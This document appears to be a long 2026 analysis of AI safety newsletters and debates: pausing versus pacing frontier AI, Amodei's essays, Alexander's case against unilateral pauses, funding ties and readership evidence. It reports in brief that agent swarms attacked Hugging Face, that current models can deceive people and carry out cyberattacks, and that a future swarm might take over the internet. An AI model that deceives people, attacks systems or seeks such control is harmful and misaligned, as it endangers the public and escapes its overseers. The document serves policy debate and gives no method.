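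Anthropic was also trying to shape the law. A draft bill it had been showing around Congress leaked in October, and Mowshowitz described it in *AI #191* as similar to the FRONTIER Act but weaker. The next month, Dario Amodei set out principles for a federal law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay on slowing AI down. He wanted states to remain free to go further in most areas, and companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness.

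Mowshowitz agreed on both points in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, but he doubted that mandatory risk reports and audits would constrain companies. A company could probably game a report if it wanted to, and Anthropic had already written one safety framework to satisfy SB 53 while keeping another as its real policy. In the same post, he supported three bills meant to hold back China's AI industry, though he said he hadn't fully read them.

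### What a pause would mean

A bill like the FRONTIER Act would let AI development continue under supervision, while an older debate is about whether to stop it. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* described a 2023 debate among people who all thought AI was dangerous but disagreed about what "pause" meant, whether one was possible, and whether it would help. They roughly agreed that in a successful pause, governments would ban models above a certain size, such as those trained with more computing power than GPT-4, and leave smaller ones legal.

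Alexander returned to the subject in Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a 2026 fictional dialogue. A supporter proposes that the United States and China negotiate a pause that each can verify, and the opponent answers that America can't pause alone. The supporter explains the proposal again and gets the same answer, and this repeats until someone cuts off the opponent's microphone.

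Along the way, the supporter suggests several objections that the opponent could have made, and replies to them:

- China might refuse. But it is losing the race, so it has more to gain from a pause than America does.
- China might sign and then cheat. Each country could monitor the other's data centers, perhaps less intrusively than nuclear inspectors work now.
- People would lose the benefits of AI. The two governments could agree in advance on what would trigger the pause and what would end it.
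- The economy would suffer. Companies would slow the training of new models but could keep running the ones people already use.

The dialogue is funny, and the confusion it mocks is common. But Alexander wrote an opponent who can't make any of these objections, so the supporter's replies go unchallenged. One reader raised some of them in an Astral Codex Ten comment, arguing that China might start cheating years into an agreement, and that even if America caught it quickly and resumed work, a ten-year lead might have shrunk to two years or vanished. Monitoring would have to catch violations early to prevent this, and the supporter says little about how it would.

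Alexander also claimed that almost nobody wants a unilateral pause, quoting the activist group PauseAI, Yudkowsky and the researcher David Krueger, all of whom want an international one. He promised to criticize anyone who did want one "just as hard as you are". By November he had found some people who did and had written a long post against them.

### Amodei's proposal and its critics

After the lab employees' open letter that summer, people had to explain how pacing AI development differed from pausing it. Daniel Eth, a safety researcher whom Mowshowitz quotes in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, compared pausing to stepping on a car's brakes. He compared pacing to not attaching a rocket engine that would take the car from 65 to 10,000 miles an hour, at least not without a way to turn it off.

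In September, Amodei (2026), the head of a leading lab, took up the idea in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and gave two reasons for slowing down. First, AI had started to help build its successors, which had sped up progress since about the summer. Second, the agents that attacked Hugging Face worried him, because a more capable swarm with the same faults could do catastrophic damage. He thought in 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet.

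Amodei had seen little point in a pause in 2023. He thought studying the dangers of AI on the models of that time was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can learn from them, and he believed that an extra year or two of this work could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed that companies let outside evaluators work inside them with nearly the same access as employees, that labs in democratic countries agree on common standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments then try to reach an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to letting in the evaluators. By December, Mowshowitz was complaining that the labs let evaluators in but didn't give them everything an employee would see.

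Several writers outside the group asked what Anthropic would gain. In *Frontier Overhangs*, Thompson (2026) allowed that the proposal might be sincere but thought a slower pace would also help the leading labs strategically. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse. But he pointed out that Anthropic was winning that competition and preparing to sell shares to the public, and he objected to letting the industry regulate itself. Neither argument shows that slowing down is a bad idea, though Karpf's is a reason for governments rather than Amodei to set the pace.

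Others doubted that anyone could carry out a slowdown. Nathan Lambert argued on ChinaTalk's podcast *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure where the frontier is, though he still preferred pacing to a pause. Alberto Romero, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, accepted that Amodei was sincere but concluded that politics would defeat his plan. Trump had rejected a slowdown, and China's Global Times had called the plan an attempt to preserve American hegemony.

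In Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, the economics writer Noah Smith summarizes the dispute over whether AI will soon improve itself at runaway speed, and questions whether that is the right thing to argue about. Ramez Naam, a technologist, sees no acceleration so far and says each gain in AI research takes exponentially more money and computing power. Anyone who agrees with him has much less reason to want a slowdown now. METR, after seeing Anthropic's internal data, guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of a recent acceleration there. Smith notes that METR used Anthropic's own measure of ability and data that outsiders can't check.

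Another difficulty is that, by Amodei's own figures, a slowdown of the extra year or two he had wished for would use up the whole American lead unless China slowed down too. In the second essay he wrote that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. His answer, according to the Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, was to restrict China's access to advanced chips and protect American models from theft. Mowshowitz finds the objection weaker because he thinks the lead is larger, especially if China had to push the frontier forward itself.

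### For and against stopping

The best case for a full pause starts from premises that Amodei accepts. If AI is about to take over AI research, people may have to pause before it does, because they won't be able to react afterward. Leaps in AI had been taking three to six months, but Samuel Hammond, a policy researcher who favors coordinated delays, expected a company that fully automated its research to make one of the same size at least every 24 hours. At that rate, the company would make at least 42 more leaps during a six-week safety review. The labs had also promised to halt if they couldn't control their models, and Senator Bernie Sanders reminded them of this in a letter in August.

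Opponents of a pause argue that it would certainly do harm, while its benefits depend on cooperation that may never come. Amodei, who calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", lost his father to a disease that became curable a few years later, and any delay in medical research would leave other families in the same position. If one side secretly broke the pause, whoever was least careful could end up with the most powerful technology in the world. Governments would also need great power over private research to enforce a pause, and they might not give that power back.

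Mowshowitz wanted Amodei to say whether he would support a pause that included every relevant country. If he would, his objection is about feasibility, and negotiations might resolve it. If he wouldn't, he owes readers a much better argument that Anthropic can build superintelligence safely. This is the right question, and a newspaper interviewer could usefully ask it.

In August, Mowshowitz didn't think a full pause was warranted, but he was much less sure than he had been two weeks earlier. Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher, had gone further and said that nobody at a frontier lab could rationally keep working to make models more capable.

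### The argument over stopping alone

In *Against SURA*, published around the start of November, Alexander criticized the idea that companies, their employees and whole countries should "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness". He still wanted a global pause, which he called Plan A, but thought it probably wouldn't happen. Humanity would then depend on Plan C, in which the companies most concerned with alignment stay ahead and use their lead to make their AI safe. He argued that if those companies stopped, or their most worried staff left, less careful people would develop advanced AI first.

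Mowshowitz replied in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*. He conceded what he considered Alexander's best point, that a global pause is unlikely and that many of the good outcomes come from the fallback. He also agreed that the fallback would suffer if every careful company stopped, but he expected a few resignations to help the campaign for a pause and perhaps the fallback too. He fully rejected justifying an evil act on the grounds that someone else would do it anyway. He also denied Alexander's claim that the rationalist community had reached a consensus for stopping unilaterally.

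The next day, in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) accused Alexander of attacking the weakest version of the idea. In Irving's version, a lab stops frontier training, moves staff to alignment and product work, and starts again if nobody follows. Alexander proposed instead that labs agree to pause only if the others join. Irving thought this could be harder to arrange than a unilateral pause, because each company would have to act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals would do, and companies seldom do that.

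Irving had also denied in August that the labs were in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by carrying on, whatever the other does. Whether they are depends on the danger. Suppose, for example, that a lab values staying in the race at 5% of what it would lose in a catastrophe. It should then stop, even alone, if doing so lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than five percentage points. Alexander objects that a careful lab might raise that chance by leaving. Much of the disagreement is about how much one lab's leaving would change the chance of catastrophe, which nobody involved can measure.

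Alexander told Oliver Habryka that a really good version of the fallback had a more than 90% chance of working. Habryka found it "extremely wild" to expect one group to solve alignment with a lead of 6 to 12 months. Alexander explained that he had started from his overall p(doom), by then 25%, and cut it by a little more than half because a well-run fallback would be better than what he expects in reality. The 90% figure is therefore his general optimism adjusted by feel, and Habryka learns nothing new from it about whether alignment can be solved in that time.

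Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, joined the debate on 28 November with *Contra Scott on SURA* (Buterin, 2026). He counted Alexander among his five greatest heroes and was unhappy to disagree with him. He compared the fallback to an American entrepreneur's openly jingoistic post about winning the race and wrote that they "amount to basically the exact same thing". In both, the good guys build dangerous AI quickly so that the bad guys don't get it first.

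Alexander answered on X, and *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) reprints part of his answer. He protested that his first choice was a mutual pause and his second a pause among the careful companies, though he accepted that the companies might fail to arrange one. His position differs in an important way from that of the entrepreneur, who wasn't waiting for negotiations to fail. But each lab would decide for itself when negotiations had failed, and every lab that wants to race has an incentive to decide early.

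In *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, StanislavKrym (2026) pointed LessWrong readers to a passage in the second essay, which said that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. A commenter noted that the company was also moving researchers from capabilities to safety. This is a partial version of what Irving proposed, and six weeks is only about a ninth of the shorter delay Amodei had wished for. Irving's argument will look stronger if other labs respond by delaying their own training, and Alexander's will look stronger if they use the time to overtake Anthropic.

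### Rival newsletters in their own terms

Narayanan and Kapoor would dispute the premise of both sides. In their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they distinguish progress in AI methods from the products companies build with them and from the much slower process of reorganizing work around them. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity because owners had to redesign the buildings and the jobs in them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread in a similar way, and most slowly where mistakes are dangerous, so a sudden improvement inside a lab wouldn't immediately give the AI power over the world.

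They want governments to make society more resilient to attacks and accidents. They think restricting who may build powerful models would concentrate power in a few companies and leave everyone exposed if one of those companies failed. The Hugging Face breach is awkward for their position because the agents did damage outside the lab even though nobody had adopted them. They could answer that ordinary security practice would have contained the breach.

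In November 2025, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who write *AI as Normal Technology*, published a joint article in Asterisk with the *AI 2027* team. The two sides agreed that AI would be a normal technology until someone built a very strong form of AGI, and that such an AGI would not be a normal technology if it were built soon. They still disagreed about whether that would happen soon, but readers could learn more about the dispute from this article than from most rebuttals.

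Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who writes *Marcus on AI*, argues that language models imitate patterns in their training data without forming a reliable picture of the world, so they invent facts and fail on unfamiliar problems. He thinks larger models won't fix this without a different design. He nevertheless signed the 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause and supported SB 1047, because an unreliable system can do harm without being superintelligent.

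Alexander argued with Marcus in 2022, when image generators couldn't handle requests such as a raven with a key in its mouth on a woman's shoulder. Alexander thought bigger models would fix such errors, and bet a reader that they would by June 2025. He claimed victory too early, retracted the claim, and finally won. Marcus had replied that fixing particular mistakes doesn't prove understanding, and the bet couldn't settle whether the models understood what they drew. OpenAI's solutions to 90 of the top 500 open mathematical problems, which Mowshowitz covered in October, are harder for Marcus to explain, though a model can prove theorems and still be unreliable at ordinary work.

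Brian Merchant, a journalist who writes *Blood in the Machine*, is most concerned with who owns AI and whom employers use it against. The newsletter shares its name with his book about the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines that threatened their livelihoods. In a 2023 Los Angeles Times column, he argued that AI companies benefit from frightening the public because claims that AI could end the world make their products seem powerful and worth buying. Slowing the development of frontier models would do little to address his concern, since employers could still replace people with existing models.

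Dean Ball opposed SB 1047. He regarded AI models as general-purpose tools and wanted the law to punish people who do harm with them rather than make developers answer in advance for every use. Yet he signed the summer letter on pacing. He said he meant a temporary slowdown, to a rate of progress still much faster than today's, and he believed things would probably go extraordinarily well with "even moderate prudence".

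Mowshowitz agreed that moderate prudence would take little effort and that the world wasn't doing even that much. But he thought Ball expected human-level AI without being "ASI pilled", and that preparing for superintelligence would take an extraordinary effort. This identifies their disagreement well. The slang is less fair, because it implies that Ball has missed a fact, when he may have considered the forecast of superintelligence and found it unlikely.

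### Answering opponents line by line

Mowshowitz's replies to whole essays are usually the fairest. In his post on Amodei's second essay, he quoted full paragraphs on preemption and liability before agreeing with them, which let readers see where Amodei asserted something without arguing for it. But he mostly avoided quoting *Against SURA*, reasoning that most of his readers had probably read it. Instead, he listed Alexander's claims in a form he hoped Alexander would accept, so newcomers again had to rely on his version of the argument. He then answered the claims in order in a second list.

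Mowshowitz's posts built from X are weaker. *The Pacing of the Frontier* quotes about 20 people or accounts, most of whom are alarmed about the speed of AI or work at the labs. It includes several hundred words by Hammond that begin "On the contrary", but not the argument Hammond was contradicting. The closest it comes to quoting an opponent of the letter is an account that compared waiting to telling children on 19 December that they can have their Christmas presents in February. Mowshowitz then guesses that opponents haven't thought about the question and just know that the proposal sounds bad.

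Naam's argument about diminishing returns and a reader's worry about late cheating are both serious reasons to oppose a slowdown or a pause. Each takes more than a sentence to state, so a writer who collects short posts will find the jokes and insults first. Even Alexander's defense of himself reached LessWrong as a single section copied from X, in a post by someone who found his position deeply distasteful.

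## How the writing is distributed and paid for

Many people read or hear these posts through a copy, an excerpt or a recording, as LessWrong readers did with Alexander's reply to Buterin. Mowshowitz's *Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund 2024 Round* (2024) has circulated in most of these forms. In it, he described helping Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype and a major donor to AI safety work, give away millions of dollars.

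### One post and its copies

Subscribers got the post by email, so they didn't have to remember to visit a website. The post is also on Substack, where anyone can read it free, comment and share the link. The writer also has a copy on WordPress, which has its own comments and presumably serves longtime readers and people who dislike Substack.

Mowshowitz also cross-posts to LessWrong. In 2021 he put *Zvi's Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF)*, about an earlier round, on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum as well as on both of his own sites. Forum users know the subject and will argue with him, but most already belong to the community, so these copies probably reach few new readers. They also split the discussion, and Mowshowitz warned Effective Altruism Forum users that he was less likely to see their comments there.

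A comment under the 2024 post links to a podcast episode of the post. Audio probably matters more for the weekly roundup, which would take an hour to read but can be listened to on a commute.

X can reach far more strangers than any of these. Jacob Coxon announced there on 8 September 2026 that he had resigned from Anthropic, and his thread had 173 million views by 25 September, according to *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026). Transformer had a little over 11,000 subscribers that April. The two numbers aren't really comparable, because a view means only that X showed someone the post, while subscribers have asked for every issue. Excerpts on X also tend to include a piece's conclusion but leave out its reasoning.

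Some of Mowshowitz's work reaches more readers because he lets anyone reprint it with his name and a link. Sites that normally pay guest authors have to pay him too, and he wants a share if an AI company pays other writers for training data. In 2024 he published a list of charities worth considering. The next year's list, *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, is also available as a website where donors can sort the entries by mission, need for money or his level of confidence. Manifund, a charity funding platform, then reprinted his entry on the Tarbell Center in Trace, its database of AI safety grants.

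A donor could therefore act on Mowshowitz's opinion without reading his newsletter. The reprint includes his "medium" confidence rating but omits the original post's warning that he did not have time to seriously investigate every group that interested him.

Other writers' roundups reach people who were looking for something else. Alexander's weekly open threads, where readers can discuss anything, begin with a few announcements. In *Open Thread 441*, he publicized a $1 million round of grants for reducing existential risk from AI and a protest outside AI companies' offices in San Francisco. He expected about half of the protesters to come from his own circle and the rest from groups such as opponents of data centers.

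Transformer also pays to find readers. Its job notice for a head of audience mentioned existing advertising campaigns on LinkedIn and offered up to $128,000 for someone to run them and manage its other promotion (Transformer, 2026). LinkedIn is a sensible place to reach officials and company staff who have never visited LessWrong. Few self-employed writers could afford to hire someone for this.

### Who recommends whom

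Substack publications can also send readers to each other through recommendation lists. The table compares five of them. The AI safety column includes research on AI trends, as well as general blogs that often discuss AI risk.

Forethought is the only one of the five that works mainly on advanced AI. The Collective Intelligence Project is interested in technology and society. Sapunov writes *Gonzo ML*, about machine learning, and Brennan writes *Thing of Things*, a blog from the rationalist diaspora. Collins is a behavioural economist.

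| Who recommends | Titles | AI safety and forecasting | Leading outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought | 12 | 10, including the AI Futures Project, Redwood, Transformer and Epoch AI, which studies AI trends | 2: SemiAnalysis and Dwarkesh Patel's podcast |
| Collective Intelligence Project | 5 | 2: Epoch AI and Newman's *Second Thoughts* | 3, including Henry Farrell's *Programmable Mutter* |
| Sapunov | 15 | 2: *Import AI* and a blog by the alignment researcher Jan Leike | 13, including *Deep Learning Weekly* and *Platformer* |
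| Brennan | 21 | 3: *Astral Codex Ten*, Katja Grace's blog, and summaries of posts from LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum | 18, including *Dracula Daily* and *The Popehat Report*, on law |
| Collins | 8 | 2: *Don't Worry About the Vase* and *Astral Codex Ten* | 6, including Ethan Mollick's *One Useful Thing* |

Ten of Forethought's twelve links stay within AI safety and forecasting. Readers who follow them would learn more about AI risk, but have probably heard of it already. The links from Sapunov and Collins are more useful for reaching new people. A machine learning engineer who reads *Gonzo ML* could find Clark and Leike through it, and someone interested in behavioural economics could find Mowshowitz through Collins. The Collective Intelligence Project links to Newman and to Farrell, a critic of AGI speculation.

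Only Epoch AI and *Astral Codex Ten* appear on more than one list. Alexander's blog covers many subjects, so its appearance on more than one is not surprising.

These five lists are only an illustration, because a different five could easily make the group look more closed or more open. Some of the classifications are also debatable, and the lists don't show how many people followed a link or whether they kept reading.

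### What readers pay for

Mowshowitz's writing is free to read. Readers can buy a subscription, but paying gets them nothing extra, and he asks them not to subscribe unless they want to give him money and can afford it. He says the payments help him justify spending more time on writing and might let him hire help.

He also sells his time for $1,000 an hour with a two-hour minimum, or $500 an hour for non-commercial projects that he thinks are fun and clearly do some good. Clients can commission posts. He can generally write one in three hours if he already knows what he wants to say, so a simple commission would cost about $3,000 at the full rate. He refuses jobs that he thinks would do more harm than good. His published terms include no commitment to label commissioned posts or name clients, though he may well do both.

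Alexander charges $10 a month, or $2.50 for students and anyone else who can't afford the full price. Paying subscribers get one or two extra articles a month, a private weekly discussion thread, occasional question sessions and early drafts. In *Subscrive Drive 2024 + Free Unlocked Posts* (2024), he reported gaining about 20,000 free subscribers a year while losing a net of about 500 paying ones. He thought fewer people considered paying because he had asked Substack to remove its usual pop-ups and its teasers for subscriber-only posts.

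He was losing roughly 10% of his paying subscribers a year. If the 500 subscribers he lost all left in one year, he had around 5,000. At the full monthly price, they would pay up to $600,000 a year. Discounts and Substack's cut would reduce that, but the remainder would still explain why he called his income embarrassingly large.

A year later, in *Subscrive Drive '25 + Free Unlocked Posts* (2025), Alexander explained more fully why paid subscriptions had been falling since 2022. Many people had subscribed when he started the blog and the New York Times covered it. After the first year, their cancellations and expired credit cards outnumbered new subscriptions. The decline had only recently begun to level out. His free readership was growing at the same time, so paid subscriptions are a poor guide to his reach.

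His paywall hardly affects the spread of AI risk ideas. The two appeals list 26 subscriber-only posts from the preceding two years, on subjects such as parenthood, nerd culture and obscure memoirs. Judging by their titles and descriptions, none is mainly about AI. His essays on AI are free to read, and paid subscriptions subsidize them.

### Grants and salaries

Donors provide most of Transformer's money. According to Transformer's *Editorial standards and ethics* (2025), its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Coefficient Giving gives away the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Transformer accepts no advertising, sponsorship or payment for articles. It promises to disclose the connection when it reports on its funders, and says they have no part in choosing, reviewing or framing stories.

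Transformer's staff can't own shares in individual companies they cover. A reporter whose spouse works at an AI company can't report directly on that company. These are good rules, but it doesn't disclose friendships. Most newspapers probably don't either, though the omission matters more in a field where so many writers, donors and lab employees know each other.

Transformer's parent, the Tarbell Center, depends heavily on one donor. Trace lists about $26 million in grants to the center between 2022 and 2026, 89% of it from Coefficient Giving and 8% from Tallinn. Those grants pay for Tarbell's fellowships and other programmes as well as Transformer. In October 2026, the center pledged to spend $10 million by the end of 2027 on AI coverage at mainstream and independent outlets (Tani 2026, *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*). The center began with $480,000 for an NPR podcast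 and $250,000 for another NPR project (Abu-Fadel 2026, *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027*).

The research groups' newsletters rely on similar funding, usually as salaries. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Redwood runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. A small part of that grant pays for its blog.

Both donors have owned stakes in Anthropic. Moskovitz invested in 2021, and in early 2025 he and Tuna moved the stake, worth an estimated $500 million that November, into a non-profit vehicle. Tuna told Forbes India's *Change agents* that they wanted to put any large return into philanthropy and "dispel any perception of conflict of interest". This removes most of their personal financial motive, but the amount they can give away still depends on Anthropic's value. Tallinn led an early investment round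 in Anthropic and remains one of its largest shareholders, according to *Someone Is Funding YOU To Help Lower P(Doom) Right Now!* (Shapira, 2026).

Much of the money for warning about AI therefore depends on AI companies doing well. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (2026), Austin Chen asked what would happen to safety funding if the leading labs lost 80% of their value, and suspected that Tallinn and Moskovitz were heavily exposed to such a loss. One commenter suggested that funding would matter much less in that case, presumably because AI would then pose less danger.

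### Newsletter writers as grant-makers

Mowshowitz and Alexander also help decide who gets donors' money. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) lists both among the twelve recommenders for a round in which Tallinn expected to give away about $19.9 million. Alexander was one of six on the Main Track, and Mowshowitz was one of three on the Freedom Track, which gave extra weight to AI's effects on freedom.

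Each recommender estimates how much good extra money would do at each organization. Tallinn decides how much each recommender can allocate. The recommenders then take turns giving $1,000 to whichever organization they value most at that point, until their money runs out. One enthusiastic recommender can therefore get an organization funded even if the others are indifferent. Mowshowitz estimated that about $1 million depended on his decisions alone, which is consistent with an equal share of the $3.29 million that his three-person track recommended.

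With well over 100 applications and little time, he relied on people he trusted to vouch for projects. He asked himself whether this favoured insiders over outsiders and answered, "Oh, hell yes." He tried to correct for it but doubted he had done enough.

The recommendations included several organizations that publish or host this kind of writing:

| Organization | Connection | Total | Main Track | Freedom Track |
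|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tarbell Fellowship | Its organization publishes Transformer | $520,000 | $507,000 | $3,000 |
| Lightcone Infrastructure | Runs LessWrong | $513,500 | $439,000 | $28,000 |
| AI Futures Project | Published *AI 2027*, which Alexander co-wrote | $505,000 | $71,000 | $352,000 |
| Balsa Policy Institute | Mowshowitz's own non-profit | $33,000 | $0 | $33,000 |
| The Midas Project | Tyler Johnston's watchdog group | $31,000 | $31,000 | $0 |

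The rest of each total came from the Fairness Track and from an average of all the recommenders' estimates.

The Balsa grant is only 1% of the Freedom Track's total, but all of it came from Mowshowitz's track. The fund's announcement gives no information about recusals, so readers can't tell whether he took part in that decision. They also can't tell whether Alexander took part in the decision to fund the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027* the following April, but most of the project's money came from the other track.

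In *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026), Mowshowitz said he had taken part in the Survival and Flourishing Fund four times and would also be an evaluator for a new funding platform from LessWrong's Oliver Habryka. The platform expected to distribute about $20 million in its first round and pays evaluators 2% of the money they direct. Mowshowitz also quotes Habryka in his newsletter and publishes on LessWrong.

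Mowshowitz told his readers about the fee and the grant-making. His role doesn't seem to have made him deferential. In his report on the 2021 round, he wrote that he had very deep disagreements with effective altruism and its central organizations, and worried that the movement was biased towards insiders. His review of Tarbell was lukewarm. He thought the center was in good shape but wasn't sure that AI journalism needed more investment, since he never had trouble finding material. But a recommender has less reason than an applicant to please the donors, so his frankness doesn't show that grant recipients feel equally free to criticize them.

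### The dispute over who is paying

Critics have long argued that these donors bought influence over the debate. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023) traced Open Philanthropy's money to congressional offices, government agencies and think tanks. Open Philanthropy had set aside nearly $3 million for the Horizon Institute for Public Service's first fellows, who worked at some of these institutions. It also gave the RAND Corporation more than $15 million that year for research on AI and biosecurity.

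Politico documented those payments well, but their effects are harder to establish. In the month of one RAND grant, a researcher there circulated a proposal for licensing advanced AI, which he said he had shared with about 40 congressional staff members. RAND denied that the money affected its recommendations, and the timing doesn't prove that it did. Horizon denied selecting people for their belief in long-term AI risks, although a 2022 document said the programme would consider candidates who shared Open Philanthropy's interest in catastrophic risks. The document also said that ideological diversity was welcome. All of this evidence concerns policy staff, and none of it shows that a donor influenced a newsletter.

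In *The Power Grab of the AI Doomers* (2026), Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*, attributes the spread of extinction fears to "a small set of extravagantly funded AI Doomers" and a credulous press. "Doomer" is a usually dismissive name for someone who thinks AI may well cause a catastrophe. She names Open Philanthropy, Buterin and Tallinn as funders of Yudkowsky's organization, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They did donate, but Yudkowsky was already making his argument on LessWrong in 2009, before Open Philanthropy existed. It seems more likely that donors found people they agreed with and helped them reach a larger audience. Their money still gives them influence, because writers with other worries may not find such rich backers.

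Her strongest point is about the institute's published list of 28 ways to enforce a ban on superintelligence research, which includes polygraphs and sting operations. People can reasonably object to those methods regardless of who paid for the list.

Partisan sites infer much more from the same payments. The Dossier's *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch* calculates that Tarbell pays reporters an average of over $7,600 for each article it supports, and treats this as proof that donors shape the coverage. Freedom Bunker's *Follow The Money* (2026) links Hashim's call for Jensen Huang to resign from Nvidia to the early investment that Transformer's main donor made in Anthropic, but reports no instruction from the donor. An editor who thought Huang had misled the public could have called for his resignation without a grant.

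The accusation's plausibility also depends on which policies a writer supports. Rules that small companies can't afford to follow might protect Anthropic from competition, so an investor could profit from them. A full pause would probably hurt Anthropic as much as any other company, so paying people to argue for one would be a poor way to protect a stake in it. Open Philanthropy told Politico that rules aimed only at frontier models would put most of the costs on companies like OpenAI and Anthropic. Critics replied that the largest companies could bear those costs most easily.

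Writing in *Model Republic* in September 2026, Tyler Johnston examined the attacks on AI safety advocates that followed Coxon's resignation. With the help of AI tools, he collected more than 10,000 posts from X, identified dozens of accounts promoting the attacks, and sorted their arguments into nine types, such as calling effective altruism a "doomer cult". All nine became much more common just after the resignation. He found that many of the accounts had ties to the White House, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, or political groups such as Leading the Future.

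The industry's political spending is as well documented as the safety donors' grants. Andreessen Horowitz funds some of the industry's political groups. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums. Semafor's *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* described it as a $100 million effort. The super PAC's first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator behind the RAISE Act.

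Johnston has much less evidence that the industry organized the posts. He searched for accounts that made these attacks, so he couldn't tell how common such views were among people without industry ties. Attacks would also have increased after such a widely seen resignation even if nobody had coordinated them. Johnston acknowledges that some of the heaviest posters had no known ties to the industry, that safety groups are well funded too, and that any powerful interest deserves suspicion. He claims only that "various signs suggest" an industry push. As founder of the Midas Project, he has himself received support from one side's donors.

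Nobody on either side appears to have produced evidence of a donor giving instructions, an editor dropping a story to please a funder, or an article changing after a payment. There is some evidence that funders don't simply control what is published. Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI* (2026) reported that the Center for AI Safety had a part in creating Humans First, a group that tries to turn conservatives against AI. The story was awkward for the center, which had received $5.2 million from Open Philanthropy, Transformer's own main funder. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* criticized the movement for working behind the scenes and leaving public debate to lobbyists and populists. That is weaker evidence of independence, since a donor who wants the movement to succeed might welcome the advice.

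Money has more clearly affected who can afford to write. Tarbell funded Kai Williams's work at the newsletter Understanding AI until its editor began paying his salary from subscriptions, according to the newsletter's *We're building a different kind of AI newsroom*. Without the grant, Williams might have written much less about AI or worked somewhere else. Comparing his articles from before and after the change would be a small but fair test of whether the source of his salary affected what he wrote.

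## The readers among engineers, investors, lab staff and policy staff

A list of important readers is weak evidence that a writer has persuaded anyone, and even weaker evidence that he has changed a decision. Some subscribers may never open a newsletter. Of those who read it, some will cite it, some will come to agree with it, and a few may act differently as a result. A congressional aide might read Mowshowitz every week and think he is wrong, or quote *AI 2027* in a memo because it supports a bill her boss already liked. An engineer might find the whole argument convincing and keep the same job.

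### How good the evidence is

Researchers could settle much of this by sending a newsletter to half of a random sample of congressional aides for a year and then comparing the two halves. The existing evidence about these writers' readers is weaker than such an experiment would provide, and some kinds are much weaker than others.

Reader surveys provide the best evidence of who reads these writers, because respondents can report their jobs and whether something they read changed their minds, but only volunteers answer. A publisher's subscriber count usually gives the right number of email addresses but doesn't show whose they are. Public lists of followers on X or Substack do show names, so they could reveal that a senator's adviser follows Scott Alexander. But following someone takes one click, and people also follow writers they dislike. First-person accounts can explain why someone changed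 their mind, which a count can't, but the people who write them tend to have unusual stories and may misremember what convinced them.

Estimates in online directories are the least reliable. YesPress's unsigned profile, *Zvi Mowshowitz*, credits his newsletter with more than 33,000 subscribers but cites no source. It also puts his p(doom) at 60–70%, then quotes him as saying he answers 50% when he has to guess. The subscriber figure is plausible given how often other writers quote him, but it isn't reliable unless Mowshowitz confirms it.

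The figures in the table are firmer, although each counts something different.

| Publication | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| *Astral Codex Ten* | About 20,000 a year | Free subscribers gained, as Alexander reported in 2024 |
| *Astral Codex Ten* | Around 5,000 | Paying subscribers, inferred from how fast he was losing them |
| *Astral Codex Ten* | 5,975 | People who took the 2025 reader survey |
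| *Astral Codex Ten* and Metaculus | 2,975 | Entrants in the 2025 forecasting contest, including some bots |
| *Transformer* | A little over 11,000 | Subscribers in April 2026 |

These audiences are small compared with a newspaper's, but for this kind of writing, who the readers are matters more than how many there are. Transformer would probably have more effect on the law with 300 readers on congressional staffs than with another 30,000 LessWrong users.

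The contest gives a little evidence that some very engaged participants are strangers to Alexander. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 419*, he congratulated the winner, Peter Wildeford, whom he already knew well. He didn't know any of the next four, and invited them to email him if they wanted publicity. They may not be regular readers, since he ran the contest with Metaculus, a forecasting website with its own users.

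### The Astral Codex Ten survey

Alexander surveys his readers about their lives and opinions. In 2025, 5,975 people responded, and about 5,500 of them let him publish their answers for others to analyze. His own summary, Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Survey Results 2025*, covers subjects such as long COVID, architecture and crime. It doesn't report readers' views on AI risk or break readers down by profession, so it can't show how many engineers, investors or officials he reaches.

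The survey's respondents are an unusual group. Only 7.4% had a favourable view of Donald Trump, up from 4.3% a year earlier. According to a commenter on Astral Codex Ten, almost 75% came from the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand or Ireland. A writer hoping to reach Trump's White House would find few of its supporters among the respondents, though officials who read the blog might not fill in a long questionnaire about it.

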